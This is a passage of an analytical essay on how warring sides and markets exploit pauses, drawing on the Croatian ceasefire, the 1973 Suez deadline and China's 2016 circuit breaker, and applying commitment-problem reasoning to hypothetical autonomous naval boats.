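An autonomous boat can be back in action in minutes, whereas South Vietnam's army needed days because many of its soldiers had gone home for the new year. But the people who authorise the boat's fire, repair it and reload it also take leave, so a holiday could still slow the response of a force made up largely of machines.

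The larger danger is that an opponent knows when a scheduled pause will start. Suppose that the two navies in the strait agree to hold fire from noon until two o'clock every Friday so that supply ships can pass. The northern navy's exploitable window is still seven minutes, but the southern commander needs a strike force for only one afternoon, instead of keeping one at sea all year in case a breaker trips. The force can sail that morning among the ordinary patrols, and its crews can rehearse in advance because they know to the minute when the gap will start. Even a harmless routine, such as updating every boat's software on the first Sunday of the month, would help an opponent in the same way.

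Machines would also follow the timetable more uniformly than South Vietnam's army did. Nghi could keep his men in Ca Mau because leave was partly a local decision, and Weyand could argue for moving his battalions. A rule written into every boat's software would allow no such exceptions unless its designers provided for them, for instance by letting a local commander keep some boats out of the pause. The other side could reasonably object, because exempt boats could also be used to attack during the pause.

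A circuit breaker avoids part of this problem because nobody knows in advance when it will trip, unless an opponent trips it deliberately. But if the pause lasts a fixed time, both sides know when it will end as soon as it begins.

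## A ceasefire used to rebuild an army: Croatia, 1992 to 1995

At Tet, the attackers used a truce of a day and a half to catch soldiers away from their posts. A ceasefire that lasts for years also gives an army time to grow stronger. By January 1992 Croatia had lost about a third of its territory to the Yugoslav army and local Serb rebels. A ceasefire then kept the front mostly still while Croatia rebuilt its army, and in August 1995 Croatia retook 10,400 square kilometres in four days.

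Croatia declared independence from Yugoslavia in June 1991. Many Serbs in its borderlands feared becoming a minority in the new state and wanted to stay joined to Serbia. With the Yugoslav army's help, they took control of those areas and proclaimed the Republic of Serbian Krajina, which no state recognised. On 2 January 1992, the Yugoslav army and Croatia signed a ceasefire in Sarajevo that opened the way for a UN Protection Force, according to Savković in *Kosta Nikolić’s Book Krajina (1991–1995). An Extended Review*.

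The peacekeepers' job was to supervise the ceasefire while the Serb-held areas disarmed, refugees returned and diplomats worked on a settlement. The disarmament failed. *Combatant Forces in the Former Yugoslavia* (1993), by the US Director of Central Intelligence, estimated that the Krajina Serbs still had about 40,000 men, 300 tanks and 430 artillery pieces in July 1993.

At first Croatia's leaders thought the pause favoured the Serbs. They feared the peacekeepers would turn the ceasefire line into a permanent border, as in Cyprus. According to Savković, this fear led them to attack in January 1993 around the Maslenica bridge, which connects the southern coast with the rest of the country. In September they attacked again, in the Medak Pocket. That operation succeeded militarily, but Croatian troops murdered Serb civilians and demolished their villages, and foreign pressure made them withdraw.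 The two sides agreed a second ceasefire in spring 1994.

### What Croatia gained

Croatia's army became better at fighting during the ceasefire, not simply bigger. By January 1992 it had already mobilised about 155,000 people, more than the 130,000 it used in its largest offensive in 1995.

In mid-1993 Croatia had 60,000 to 80,000 soldiers deployed and a reserve of about 100,000. It had captured about 250 tanks from the Yugoslav army. Only about 20,000 soldiers were regulars, and the best served in seven professional Guards brigades. Conscripts got two months of basic training, junior officers were scarce, and some reserve units had dissolved when Serb forces attacked them. American intelligence concluded that Croatia could retake parts of the Serb-held land but could not expel the Serb forces, whose heavy weapons would soon stop any advance. It added that six to 12 months without fighting,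 and enough money, would strengthen Croatia in both attack and defence. Croatia had nearly two years before its next big offensive, interrupted mainly by the fighting at Medak.

A UN arms embargo had covered all of Yugoslavia since September 1991. It favoured the Serbs at first because they had the Yugoslav army's heavy weapons, but weapons still got in. The Independent reported in the summer of 1995 that Croatia had obtained arms and training mainly from the former Warsaw Pact. The United States ignored arms smuggling into Croatia and Bosnia, according to *The War in Croatia, 1991-1995*, a summary by a joint team of Croatian and Serb scholars. Beelman (1997) described how the American ambassador in Zagreb asked the CIA's station chief to tell Croatian intelligence that Washington did not object to Iran supplying arms to Bosnia's government. In November 1994 the United States stopped observing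 the embargo on Bosnia. Arms shipments to Bosnia crossed Croatia, so the Croatian army could supply itself from them.

Retired American officers working for a private company trained the Croatian army for 14 weeks in early 1995, officially to prepare it for cooperation with NATO. *The War in Croatia* describes this "democracy training" as a cover for lessons in tactics and help with planning operations. The company and both governments denied it.

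Croatia also improved its position by fighting where the ceasefire did not apply. In March 1994 it made peace with Bosnia's mainly Muslim government, which became its ally. From November 1994 Croatian troops advanced through western Bosnia, behind Krajina. By the end of July 1995 they had cut off Knin, the Krajina capital, from the Bosnian Serbs.

Outsiders could see that Croatia was getting stronger, but not by how much. In the summer of 1995, the UN estimated that Croatia's regular army had up to 110,000 soldiers, while British intelligence estimated 70,000, even though peacekeepers had been in the country for three years.

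### Flash and Storm

In Operation Flash, which began on 1 May 1995, about 7,200 Croatian troops attacked western Slavonia, a Serb-held area east of Zagreb with some 4,000 defenders. The immediate cause was a dispute over a motorway that the Krajina Serbs had closed. Many defenders fled before the Croatians reached them, and organised resistance ended on the third day. At least half of the area's Serbs left. Krajina's president, Milan Martić, responded by firing rockets at Zagreb.

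Operation Storm began at dawn on 4 August. About 130,000 Croatian soldiers attacked 27,000 to 34,000 Krajina Serbs along a 630-kilometre front. Croatia had planned for four to five days and declared the operation complete on the evening of 7 August. Human Rights Watch's *Impunity for Abuses Committed During "Operation Storm"* (1996) put the length of the offensive at only 36 hours. Two years earlier, American intelligence had thought Croatia incapable of such a victory.

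Croatia lost about 200 soldiers, and the Krajina Serbs lost about 560. Counts of Serb civilian deaths vary widely. Human Rights Watch reported 116 deaths during the offensive, Croatia reports 214, and Serbian sources list 1,192 dead or missing. Croatian soldiers looted and burned Serb homes for weeks afterwards and murdered several hundred people, most of them elderly, according to *The War in Croatia*.

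Between 150,000 and 200,000 Serbs fled, almost the entire Serb population of the area. Earlier in the war, Serb forces had driven out 170,000 to 250,000 Croats and other non-Serbs. Why the Serbs left in 1995 is still disputed. Krajina's authorities had ordered an evacuation on the first day. According to SENSE Centar, judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that this order had little or no effect and that people left mainly because they feared the shelling and the crimes of Croatian troops. In 2012 the appeals judges acquitted the convicted generals by three votes to two. *The War in Croatia* finds no evidence that Croatia's president, Franjo Tuđman, had planned the exodus, though he had long expected the reconquest to cause it.

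### Why the Serb side did not gain equally

Both sides had the same three and a half years, but Croatia was a recognised state with revenue, foreign friends and ways around the embargo. Krajina depended on Serbia, which was itself under economic sanctions, so its army wore down during the pause. In December 1993 Krajina's general staff reported shortages of food, clothes, heating and petrol. According to Savković, the staff calculated that the army needed about $308 million for 1994 and hoped, at best, to receive a quarter of that. American intelligence had already warned that Krajina probably could not keep its tanks and guns working for long without outside help.

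Krajina also weakened its own army by joining attacks on Bihać, a Bosnian government enclave to its rear, in late 1994 and again in July 1995. The first attack exhausted supplies, led to NATO bombing and gave Croatia a reason to intervene. When Operation Storm began, many Krajina units were still facing Bihać. About 3,500 of the 9,000 men opposite the Croatian corps from Zagreb were engaged with Bosnian troops behind them.

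Krajina's allies were pulling back. The Belgrade weekly Vreme noted that the Bosnian Serbs sent no help when western Slavonia fell. On 12 May 1995 Yugoslavia's leaders decided to end military aid to every Serb-held part of Croatia except eastern Slavonia, which borders Serbia. Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, did send Krajina a new commander and thousands of forcibly conscripted men, but the Yugoslav army stayed out of Operation Storm.

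Krajina could have negotiated a settlement while it still had bargaining power. In January 1995 American, Russian, European and UN negotiators offered it wide autonomy within Croatia under the Z-4 plan, but its leaders refused even to receive the document. Sources disagree about the last talks, in Geneva on 3 August. *Vreme* reported that Krajina's delegates signed the plan, while *The War in Croatia* says their government refused it again. Croatia attacked the next morning. Tuđman had already told an American diplomat that his army could take most of Krajina within eight days, so he had little reason to accept less in negotiations.

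### The commitment problem

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a deal to a war, but one of them cannot credibly promise to keep the deal once it becomes stronger. James Fearon in 1995 gave this as one reason rational states fight wars that leave both worse off. Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that if power will shift far and fast enough, the stronger side will use its advantage before losing it.

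Suppose that control of the strait is worth 100 points to the two navies and that a war would do 10 points of damage to each side. The south would have a 60% chance of winning today. A pause would let the north repair its boats, which would reduce the south's chance to 30%.

If the south fights now, it can expect 60 − 10 = 50 points, and the north can expect 40 − 10 = 30. If the south waits, the north can expect 70 − 10 = 60 from a war after the pause, so it will never settle for less. That leaves the south with at most 40, so the south does better by attacking before the repairs are finished.

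Both would gain if the north promised the south 55 points after the pause and kept 45 for itself. The south would get more than the 50 it expects from fighting now, and the north more than its 30. But once its boats were ready, the north could get 60 by fighting, so the south has no reason to believe the promise. In this example, the south should break the pause early whenever:

expected loss from the shift in power > both sides' combined cost of war

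Here the repairs lower the south's chance by 30 points, which is more than the 20 points the two sides would lose by fighting. If the repairs lowered it only to 45%, the drop would be 15 points, and the north could keep its promise without regretting it. A pause that changes the balance only slightly therefore gives neither side a reason to break it.

The Croatian case fits this theory only partly. Under the theory, Krajina should have fought or settled in 1993, when it had far more heavy weapons than Croatia but was about to weaken. It did neither. Its leaders may have expected Belgrade to rescue them, in which case they did not think they were declining. Croatia's attack at Maslenica fits the theory better, except that Croatia had misjudged which side would gain from waiting. A state can break a pause early because it wrongly believes the pause helps its opponent.

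### Iran's missiles in the truce of 2026

The war that the United States and Israel fought with Iran from 28 February to 8 April 2026 shows how hard it can be to measure what an opponent has rebuilt. Intelligence estimates in March indicated that Iran had about 60% of its pre-war missiles. By June it had about three-quarters of its pre-war munitions, probably including new Russian missiles, according to Western assessments in the South China Morning Post's *How Iran used US ceasefire to replenish its depleted missile stockpiles* (2026). President Trump put the figure for missiles at 21% or 22% that month. In November American officials estimated that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, about half of the pre-war number, according to i24NEWS's *Iran still holds half of pre-war missile arsenal* (2026). This figure is lower than the one in the June assessments, but it does not necessarily mean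 that the arsenal shrank, because those assessments covered munitions and the November estimate covered missiles.

For an opponent deciding whether to end a truce, how fast the other side is rebuilding matters more than how many weapons it has now. In *Iran rebuilds missile and drone factories, replenishes arsenal despite US-Israeli strikes*, Ben Ari (2026) reports that Western officials told Bloomberg in October that Iran was rebuilding its factories, a claim the White House disputed. In *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production*, Lamson (2026) thought it more likely that Iran was assembling missiles from parts made before the war. Those parts could yield hundreds or even thousands of weapons before running out. If Lamson is right, Iran's opponents lose less by waiting than they would if the factories were recovering.

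### What machines could do in ten minutes

Ten minutes is too short to smuggle in tanks or train officers. Nobody has reported how an autonomous force would use a pause of that length, so any account must be inferred from what such machines need.

Boats on both sides could recharge during a pause. If a southern supply ship can add 3% of a full battery per minute and a northern one 1%, then after a ten-minute pause, southern boats that stopped at 50% will restart at 80% and northern boats at 60%. As in Croatia, an equal pause helps the side with better supplies. The northern navy would see the southern boats gather around their supply ship, but it could not read their battery levels.

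They could also move. At 20 metres a second, a boat covers 12 kilometres in ten minutes, enough to get behind a patrol. Radar would clearly show the movement.

Mapping the halted opponent would be harder to detect. If sensors stay on, as Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose, each side could locate stopped boats more easily than moving ones. The other side can detect an active radar by its transmissions, but cameras and radio receivers work without transmitting.

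Software changes are the least visible of all. After a first exchange of fire, engineers could update every boat at once with new target descriptions or a fix for the jamming they had just encountered. Croatia needed years to improve its brigades, but a good update could improve a whole fleet before the pause ended. Most updates would probably matter little, and a hurried one could make the boats worse. But an outside observer could not tell whether an update was decisive or useless, or whether there had been one at all.

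Even a pause in which nobody recharged or updated anything could create a commitment problem. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), following Powell, explained that an advantage in striking first works like a large and rapid shift in power, because a side that doesn't strike lets its opponent have that advantage. If each navy has spent the pause locating the other's boats, whichever fires first may sink much of the opposing fleet, so each has a reason to fire before the pause ends.

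The navies could agree not to move during a pause and check this by radar. They could also agree not to change their software, but a cautious commander would assume the other side had changed its own anyway.

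## Fighting for ground around a ceasefire deadline: Suez, October 1973

Unlike Croatia, which gained from a ceasefire that lasted for years, Israel gained in October 1973 from the two days after a ceasefire was due to begin. The war that Egypt and Syria had started on 6 October was in its third week when the UN Security Council gave the armies twelve hours to stop. Israeli troops fought on past the deadline and surrounded an Egyptian army, and within three days the United States had put its nuclear forces on alert.

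Egyptian troops had crossed the Suez Canal at the start of the war and dug in on the east bank. In mid-October Israeli forces crossed to the west bank and pushed south behind Egypt's Third Army, which held the southern part of the front. Stein (2001) puts the army's strength at 15,000 men, while an official history by the U.S. Department of Defense gives 20,000 men and 200 tanks. The army's supplies came by road from Cairo, so Israel could trap it by cutting a few roads.

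### What Kissinger told the Israelis

Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, agreed the ceasefire text with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Moscow on 21 October. The Soviet Union armed Egypt and wanted the fighting to stop quickly. The United States armed Israel, which was winning. Declassified records in *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr, 2003) show that Kissinger told the American ambassador at the UN to proceed "at a deliberate pace".

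A communications failure then delayed Kissinger's messages to Israel by several hours. To make up for the delay, he cabled Simcha Dinitz, Israel's ambassador in Washington, that he could accept Israel taking "slightly longer" than the planned twelve hours, but he did not say how much longer.

The Council adopted Resolution 338 at 6:52 a.m. Suez time on 22 October and set the ceasefire deadline for 6:52 that evening. The resolution told the forces to stop in the positions "they now occupy", which could mean their positions that morning or at the deadline. Israel chose the later reading, agreeing in a statement reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War* (1973) to stay where its troops stood when the ceasefire took effect, provided that the other side stopped too.

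That afternoon Kissinger met Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, in Tel Aviv. He told her to expect no "violent protests from Washington" if something happened overnight while he was flying home. Meir said that if the Egyptians did not stop, Israel would not. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, Kissinger added, "Even if they do." At 4:15 p.m. Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, told Kissinger that the army had not managed to "finish" the Third Army and would need two or three more days. Kissinger did not warn him against trying. The briefing ended two hours before the deadline.

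In a later book, Kissinger claimed that he had used the talks with Meir to establish the ceasefire. The records Burr published suggest that Kissinger also weakened it. He admitted elsewhere to "a sinking feeling" that he might have emboldened the Israelis, and he seems to have expected them to keep fighting for only a few hours past the deadline. But Israel's commanders already wanted several more days, because they feared that the Egyptians would use a ceasefire to regroup. They might have fought on without his encouragement.

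### From the deadline to the encirclement

American officials recorded that the ceasefire took effect at 7:12 p.m., 20 minutes late. By then Israeli troops were positioned across important roads from Cairo to Ismailia and Suez, and the Third Army was close to being cut off. A day earlier, American defence intelligence had estimated that if Israel cut the roads, Egyptian units on the east bank would have three to five days of supplies.

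Within hours Israel accused the Third Army of breaking the ceasefire. By the next day Meir put the number of Egyptian violations at 17, and she sent Kissinger her personal assurance that Israel had initiated none of the fighting, according to the U.S. State Department's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation*. But Sadat's press adviser told *Time* that Israel was "cheating on the ceasefire, and the U.S. is helping it to cheat".

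Burr concludes that nobody knows who moved first. Both sides had a motive, since the Egyptians needed to reopen their supply roads and the Israelis could close the rest with only a short advance. It is clearer that Israel did more, sending large quantities of equipment across the canal during the night and going on the offensive. The State Department's intelligence chief, Ray Cline, judged on 24 October that Israel was violating the ceasefire to isolate the Third Army and had "no real interest" in stopping.

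Meir told the American ambassador that her troops had orders to keep fighting until the Egyptians stopped. Under such an order, a few shots from an Egyptian platoon that had not heard about the ceasefire could justify an advance by a whole division. Brown, Gould and Hamilton suggest that a circuit breaker should let defenders respond in proportion. This would at least rule out answering a few shots with a division, if the two sides could agree on what was proportionate.

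In Washington, six hours behind Suez, Kissinger learned at 4 a.m. on 23 October that fighting had resumed. Brezhnev protested over the hotline at 12:36 p.m., and President Nixon replied 34 minutes later that he understood the Egyptians had broken the ceasefire, according to the notes to Brezhnev's *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*. That afternoon Kissinger described the trouble to his staff as a "little flap".

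Meanwhile, the Soviets had proposed a second resolution to send the armies back to where they had stood when the Council adopted the first. Kissinger told Dinitz that he could not accept this and wanted them to return to where they had stood when the ceasefire took effect. His version would let Israel keep whatever it had captured in the twelve hours between the first resolution's adoption and the ceasefire. The Council adopted his version in Resolution 339 on the afternoon of 23 October in New York, late evening at Suez. The resolution also provided for UN observers, some of whom were already in Cairo but not at the front.

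Israeli troops fought on towards the port of Adabiya, south of Suez, and entered Suez itself. On 24 October Israel assured Washington that it had not advanced since seven that morning. At 3:40 p.m. Kissinger told Dinitz that the United States supported the strongest call for observing the ceasefire. But he had told his UN ambassador "to delay and confuse" the issue of returning to the original line.

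### The nuclear alert

Sadat asked the United States and the Soviet Union to send troops to enforce the ceasefire. At 9:35 p.m. in Washington on 24 October, the Soviet ambassador telephoned Kissinger with a letter from Brezhnev proposing that the two countries do so together. Brezhnev wrote in *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* that if the Americans refused, the Soviet Union would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally".

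Kissinger, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and five other officials met at the White House at about 10:40 p.m. Nixon, distraught over the Watergate scandal, was asleep, and Kissinger and the White House chief of staff chose not to wake him. The officials knew that seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert and that Soviet supply flights to the Middle East had stopped. They feared that the Soviets were preparing the aircraft to carry troops. At 11:41 p.m. the chairman of the joint chiefs ordered American forces worldwide to DEFCON 3, their highest state of readiness since the Cuban Missile Crisis. The group also alerted the 82nd Airborne Division, moved two aircraft carriers towards the eastern Mediterranean and recalled 75 B-52 bombers from Guam.

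Each government had misread the other. Brezhnev had added the threat himself as a bluff, and his government had no serious plan to intervene. He suspected, with some reason, that Kissinger had made a secret deal in Tel Aviv. His information from the front may also have been out of date, because he described an Israeli onslaught while American reports described quiet. When the Soviets detected the alert, Brezhnev rejected colleagues' advice to mobilise and waited for Nixon to explain himself.

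Schlesinger told reporters two days later that the United States and the Soviet Union had been "very far away from a confrontation". He had reason to play down the danger, but Brezhnev's restraint suggests Schlesinger was largely right. Even so, the ceasefire had brought the superpowers closer to fighting each other, although it was meant to keep them out of the war.

On the afternoon of 25 October the Council passed Resolution 340, demanding an immediate ceasefire and a return to the positions of 22 October, and creating a UN force to supervise it. The next morning the Third Army tried to break out, and Israeli air and ground forces drove it back. At about 11 p.m. in Washington, Kissinger told Dinitz that Israel would not be allowed to destroy the army, and that the United States would join other Council members in taking up the matter unless Israel agreed by 8 a.m. to let in food and other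 non-military supplies. Israel agreed at 6:20 a.m. to a supply convoy and direct talks with Egypt, and Israeli and Egyptian generals met on the Cairo–Suez road on 28 October.

Israel gave way over a food convoy within hours of a firm American threat. It had less at stake over the convoy than over the encirclement itself, but the episode suggests that an equally firm warning on 22 October might have stopped the advance sooner.

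### Why the last hours were worth fighting for

In ordinary fighting, an army that captures a hill may lose it again the next day. If it captures the hill just before a ceasefire that freezes everyone in place, the enemy has no time to take it back. The gain from an attack near the deadline is roughly:

value of the ground × chance of keeping it − cost of taking it − expected penalty

Suppose that an islet in the strait is worth 10 points to the southern navy, and that the navy would lose boats worth 5 points in a landing. In the middle of a war, the north would retake the islet 60% of the time, so the landing would gain the south 4 points on average, for a net loss of 1. In the last hour before a ceasefire, the south can expect to keep the islet, so the same landing would have a net gain of 5 points.

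The south may still gain by landing an hour after the deadline. If nobody has recorded who held the islet, the south might have an 80% chance of keeping it. Its expected gain would then be 8 − 5 = 3 points, so only an expected penalty of more than 3 points would deter the landing.

At Suez, each term favoured Israel. The last few kilometres were worth far more than the earlier ones because they completed the encirclement of an army. Israel was likely to keep them, since no agreed map showed where the line had been. Kissinger had also indicated that Washington would not punish Israel for fighting briefly past the deadline, although he had not foreseen the superpower crisis that followed.

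The best time to attack is the last moment at which the attack can still succeed, because that leaves the opponent the least time to respond. For an armoured division, that may be half a day before the deadline, and for a swarm of fast boats, a few minutes. Commanders on both sides might therefore hold their reserves until the end. The deadline is fixed, so the navies cannot bring the halt forward by their actions, as they could in the magnet effect.

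### Other last-minute offensives

Making ground worthless to capture does not by itself stop people fighting over it before a ceasefire. The First World War's armistice was signed shortly after 5 a.m. on 11 November 1918 and took effect at 11 a.m. The historian Joseph Persico estimated that the two sides together suffered almost 11,000 casualties that day, including more than 2,700 dead. Hardly any of the fighting was over ground that an army could keep, because the armistice required Germany to leave France and Belgium within about two weeks. Some Allied commanders let their men wait for 11 o'clock. Others kept attacking because they had standing orders to press on, doubted that the armistice would hold or wanted a last success. An American division attacked the town of Stenay partly because its commander wanted the baths there for his troops.

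The Vietnam ceasefire of January 1973 resembled Suez more closely. Negotiators initialled the agreement on 23 January, and it took effect at 8 a.m. Saigon time on 28 January. The forces in South Vietnam were to stay in place, and a joint commission was to decide later which side controlled which area. Both sides seized ground at the last minute, but it was worth little because neither stopped fighting. In the final days communist troops entered several hundred hamlets and raised their flags, but the South Vietnamese army retook most of them in the following weeks. South Vietnamese troops reached the naval base at Cua Viet, near the northern front, just before the deadline but lost it three days later.

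On 11 August 2006 the UN Security Council called for an end to the war between Israel and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. Israel began a larger ground offensive the same day, and more than 30 of its soldiers died before the ceasefire began at 8 a.m. on 14 August. The resolution required Israeli troops to withdraw as Lebanese and UN forces moved in, so Israel could not expect to keep the ground it took. Its leaders hoped, among other things, to improve the terms. The Winograd Commission, an Israeli government inquiry, later found that the decision to attack was reasonable, but that the offensive had not reduced Hezbollah's rocket fire and its effect on the settlement was unclear.

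In October 2026, Russia's defence ministry accused Ukraine of repeatedly striking the Russian-held town of Oleshky before a planned humanitarian truce (The Moscow Times, *Russia Accuses Ukraine of Launching Strikes Against Oleshky Ahead of Ceasefire*, 2026).

### Remedies and their costs

A ceasefire that takes effect immediately gives neither side time to seize ground before a deadline. At Suez it would have denied Israel twelve hours of lawful advance, though Israel carried out much of the encirclement after the deadline. An immediate ceasefire also causes confusion, because some units will not have heard the order and will keep shooting, and their opponents may take this for a deliberate violation. An order could reach most of a fleet of autonomous boats in a second, but not a boat whose radio the enemy was jamming.

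A ceasefire that takes effect immediately can also shift the rush for ground into the negotiations. Israel was already advancing while Kissinger negotiated in Moscow, and he drew out the talks partly to give Israel time. The two sides can prevent this by halting the fighting as soon as talks begin, but the winning side then gives up its leverage. In November 1918, Marshal Foch, the Allied commander, refused the German delegates' request for an immediate halt while they discussed terms.

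Returning forces to earlier lines removes the reward for a late advance, if someone can enforce the return. The Security Council demanded such a return twice in October 1973, and Israel did not comply. Sheehan (1976) recounted in *Step by Step in the Middle East* that Egypt insisted on the lines of 22 October and Meir answered that they were impossible to establish. American officials decided to deal with the dispute as part of a wider separation of forces, according to the CIA's *Minutes of WSAG Meeting*. Israel left the west bank of the canal under the separation agreement signed in January 1974. In the meantime, it had been able to use the Third Army's supplies as a bargaining tool, so it benefited from the late advance even though it did not keep the ground.

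If forces must return to where they stood the day before the ceasefire announcement, nobody gains from a last-minute attack. But an advancing army would have to give up ground it lost soldiers to take before the ceasefire began, so it has less reason to agree.

Recording positions in advance would answer Meir's objection, but Israel had kept the exact location of its forces secret for days, even from the Americans who were supplying it. Mapping positions also takes time, and fighting may continue while it is done. In the Korean War, negotiators agreed in November 1951 that the current front would be the armistice line if they settled everything else within 30 days. They missed the deadline, and the war lasted until July 1953. American commanders complained that Chinese and North Korean troops had used the month to dig in, since it was hardly worth attacking them for ground that might soon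 be handed back.

Autonomous boats could record their positions more easily, since they already track them by the second. Each navy could send a neutral body an encrypted record at the deadline and hand over the key only if a dispute arose. This would keep positions secret until then and prevent either side from changing the record later. A navy could still lie in the original record, for example by recording boats at an islet they would not reach for another hour. To catch that, the neutral body would need satellite images or its own observers, arranged before the deadline.

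## Rushing to act before a halt: China's stock market, January 2016

A circuit breaker can trip sooner because people rush to trade before it does, whereas the deadline at Suez was fixed. This magnet effect appeared to shut China's stock market twice in four days in January 2016.

### Two closures in four days

Chinese share prices rose sharply in early 2015 and then crashed. The CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, fell 45% between June and August. China's securities regulator responded with a market-wide circuit breaker, which took effect on 1 January 2016. If the index moved 5% up or down from the previous day's close, all trading in shares, index futures and options stopped for 15 minutes. If it moved 7%, trading stopped for the rest of the day.

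The market first opened under this rule on 4 January. Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, give the times at which the breaker tripped that day and again on 7 January:

| | 4 January | 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Trading opens | 9:30 a.m. | 9:30 a.m. |
| Index down 5%, 15-minute halt begins | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading resumes | 1:27 p.m. | 9:57 a.m. |
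| Index down 7%, market closes for the day | 1:33 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |

On 7 January people could trade for only 14 minutes, the shortest trading day on record in China, according to Quartz's *It took only 14 trading minutes to break China's stock market today*. The Bank of Finland's institute BOFIT (2016) reported that shares had by then fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since the end of December. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

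Investors had other reasons to sell. A survey of Chinese factories showed activity shrinking for the tenth month in a row, according to Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017). South China Morning Post's *Black debut China markets suspend business after 7 cent fall* (2016) attributed the fall in share prices across Asia on 4 January to poor Chinese economic data. On 7 January China's central bank set the yuan's reference rate at its lowest against the dollar since March 2011, and selling followed, according to Schaeffer's *Overseas Trading* (2016). After that day's closure, regulators also limited how much large shareholders could sell in any three months, so they probably did not think the breaker was the only problem. Jian and colleagues write that no major economic news came out while the breaker was in force, which is hard to reconcile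 with the fall in the yuan.

### Two points from closure

On 4 January the index took 132 minutes of trading to fall 5%, then about six minutes to fall two more percentage points. On 7 January the same two falls took 12 minutes and about one minute.

Some of this acceleration can be explained without a magnet effect. People kept deciding to sell during the halt, and their orders all reached the market when it reopened. On the morning of 7 January, the index had been falling by about 0.4 percentage points a minute. Fifteen minutes of selling at that pace would have lowered it by another six points, three times the further two-point drop that closed the market. On 4 January, the average pace before the halt was under 0.04 points a minute, which would have lowered the index by only about half a point in 15 minutes. Orders that built up during the halt therefore explain the second drop on 4 January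 much less well.

The rule gave investors another reason to sell. It measured every move from the previous day's close, and the first halt did not change that baseline. When the market reopened, a further fall of two percentage points would close it until the next morning, and investors had had 15 minutes to consider that.

When trading resumed on 4 January, volume rose to its highest of the day. A senior trader at a large brokerage said that "investors rushed to the door" because they feared further falls, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). Analysts cited by the German broadcaster DW instead blamed the fear of being unable to sell. Only the second fear depends on the circuit breaker, since people who expect prices to fall will sell in any market.

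Suppose that an investor must sell shares by the evening to repay a loan. Selling at once into a falling market costs 1 yuan a share more than selling patiently, and being locked in until the next day would cost 4 yuan. The investor should hurry if:

chance of closure × cost of being locked in > extra cost of selling at once

On an ordinary morning the chance of closure might be 5%, which makes the left side 0.2 yuan, so the investor waits. After a 5% fall, when a further fall of two percentage points would close the market, the chance might be 50%. The left side is then 2 yuan, and the investor sells. That sale lowers the price a little, which raises the chance of closure. If the market closed only after a 20% fall, the chance might still be below 25% after the first halt, and this investor would keep waiting.

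American regulators had already seen two closely spaced triggers trip in one afternoon. By 2:36 p.m. on 27 October 1997, the Dow Jones index had fallen 350 points, or 4.54%, and the exchanges halted trading for half an hour. Trading resumed at 3:06, and by 3:30 the fall had reached 550 points, about 7%, which closed the market early (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*). The market steadied the next day. Regulators later spread the triggers much more widely, and they are now 7%, 13% and 20%. The first two halt trading for 15 minutes, and the third closes the market for the day.

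In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the American market hit its 7% trigger four times in ten days but never fell as far as 13%, according to Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. This fits the idea that a wider gap between triggers gives people less reason to rush, although four halts in one crisis are thin evidence. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, presented its own research as evidence that the American halts worked. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, told Vereckey that the market would probably have been fine without them.

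### Two theories of the rush

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed how a circuit breaker could make prices swing more. In the model, investors must trade within two periods for reasons unrelated to the share's value, such as a bill to pay. Without a circuit breaker, they spread their orders over both periods because a large order moves the price against them. With one, if the price is close to the level that triggers a halt, they trade everything in the first period, when fewer people are ready to take the other side, because they fear the market will be shut in the second. This moves the price further and makes a halt more likely.

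For example, suppose that a fund must sell 1,000 shares, and the price is 1.5% above the level that triggers a halt. If the fund sells 500 shares, the price falls by 1%, and buyers restore it before the fund sells the other 500, so trading continues. If the fund sells all 1,000 at once, the price falls by 2% and trading halts. The fund has already sold its shares, but investors who waited can't sell theirs during the halt.

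In Chen, Petukhov and Wang's model, investors trade because they disagree about how fast a company's dividends will grow, not because anyone needs cash. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares, and while the market is open they can adjust their holdings as news arrives. Without a circuit breaker, the share price is an average of what the two groups think the share is worth, weighted by their wealth.

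Optimists with debts might default if the market closes, because they can no longer cut their losses. They therefore have to pay off their loans by the time it closes, and the price must fall to the pessimists' valuation for the pessimists to hold the shares the optimists give up. Suppose optimists value a share at 110 yuan and pessimists at 90. If the optimists own 80% of the wealth, the price is normally 106 yuan, but it must fall to 90 when the market closes. If each group owns half, the price falls only from 100 to 90. The breaker therefore causes a larger fall when there are few pessimists, which surprised Chen and colleagues.

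The optimists anticipate this and start selling before the price reaches the trigger. As the price approaches the trigger, it becomes more volatile and more likely to reach that level than it would be in a market without one. This difference in likelihood is negligible when the price is far from the trigger, grows as the price gets closer, and disappears when the price is so close that it would reach that level anyway.

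In Subrahmanyam's model, the rush comes from people who must trade and fear missing their chance. In Chen and colleagues' model, it comes from people who fear being stuck with a risky position. Neither model requires panic or stupidity, and in both, everyone knows the rule.

Circuit breakers can still help. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) describes them as the standard tool against market runs, in which falling prices cause further falls, much like a run on a bank. In the 2017 model, a tight trigger also makes very large daily price swings rarer but medium-sized ones more common.

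In the model, a circuit breaker makes large price moves more likely. If the same is true in real markets, regulators who choose a trigger by looking at how often prices moved by 5% before the breaker existed will underestimate how often it will trip and set it too tight. Chen told Vereckey that China needed a wider trigger than the United States because Chinese share prices move more in normal times. He also advised regulators to look for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone.

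### Evidence from published limits

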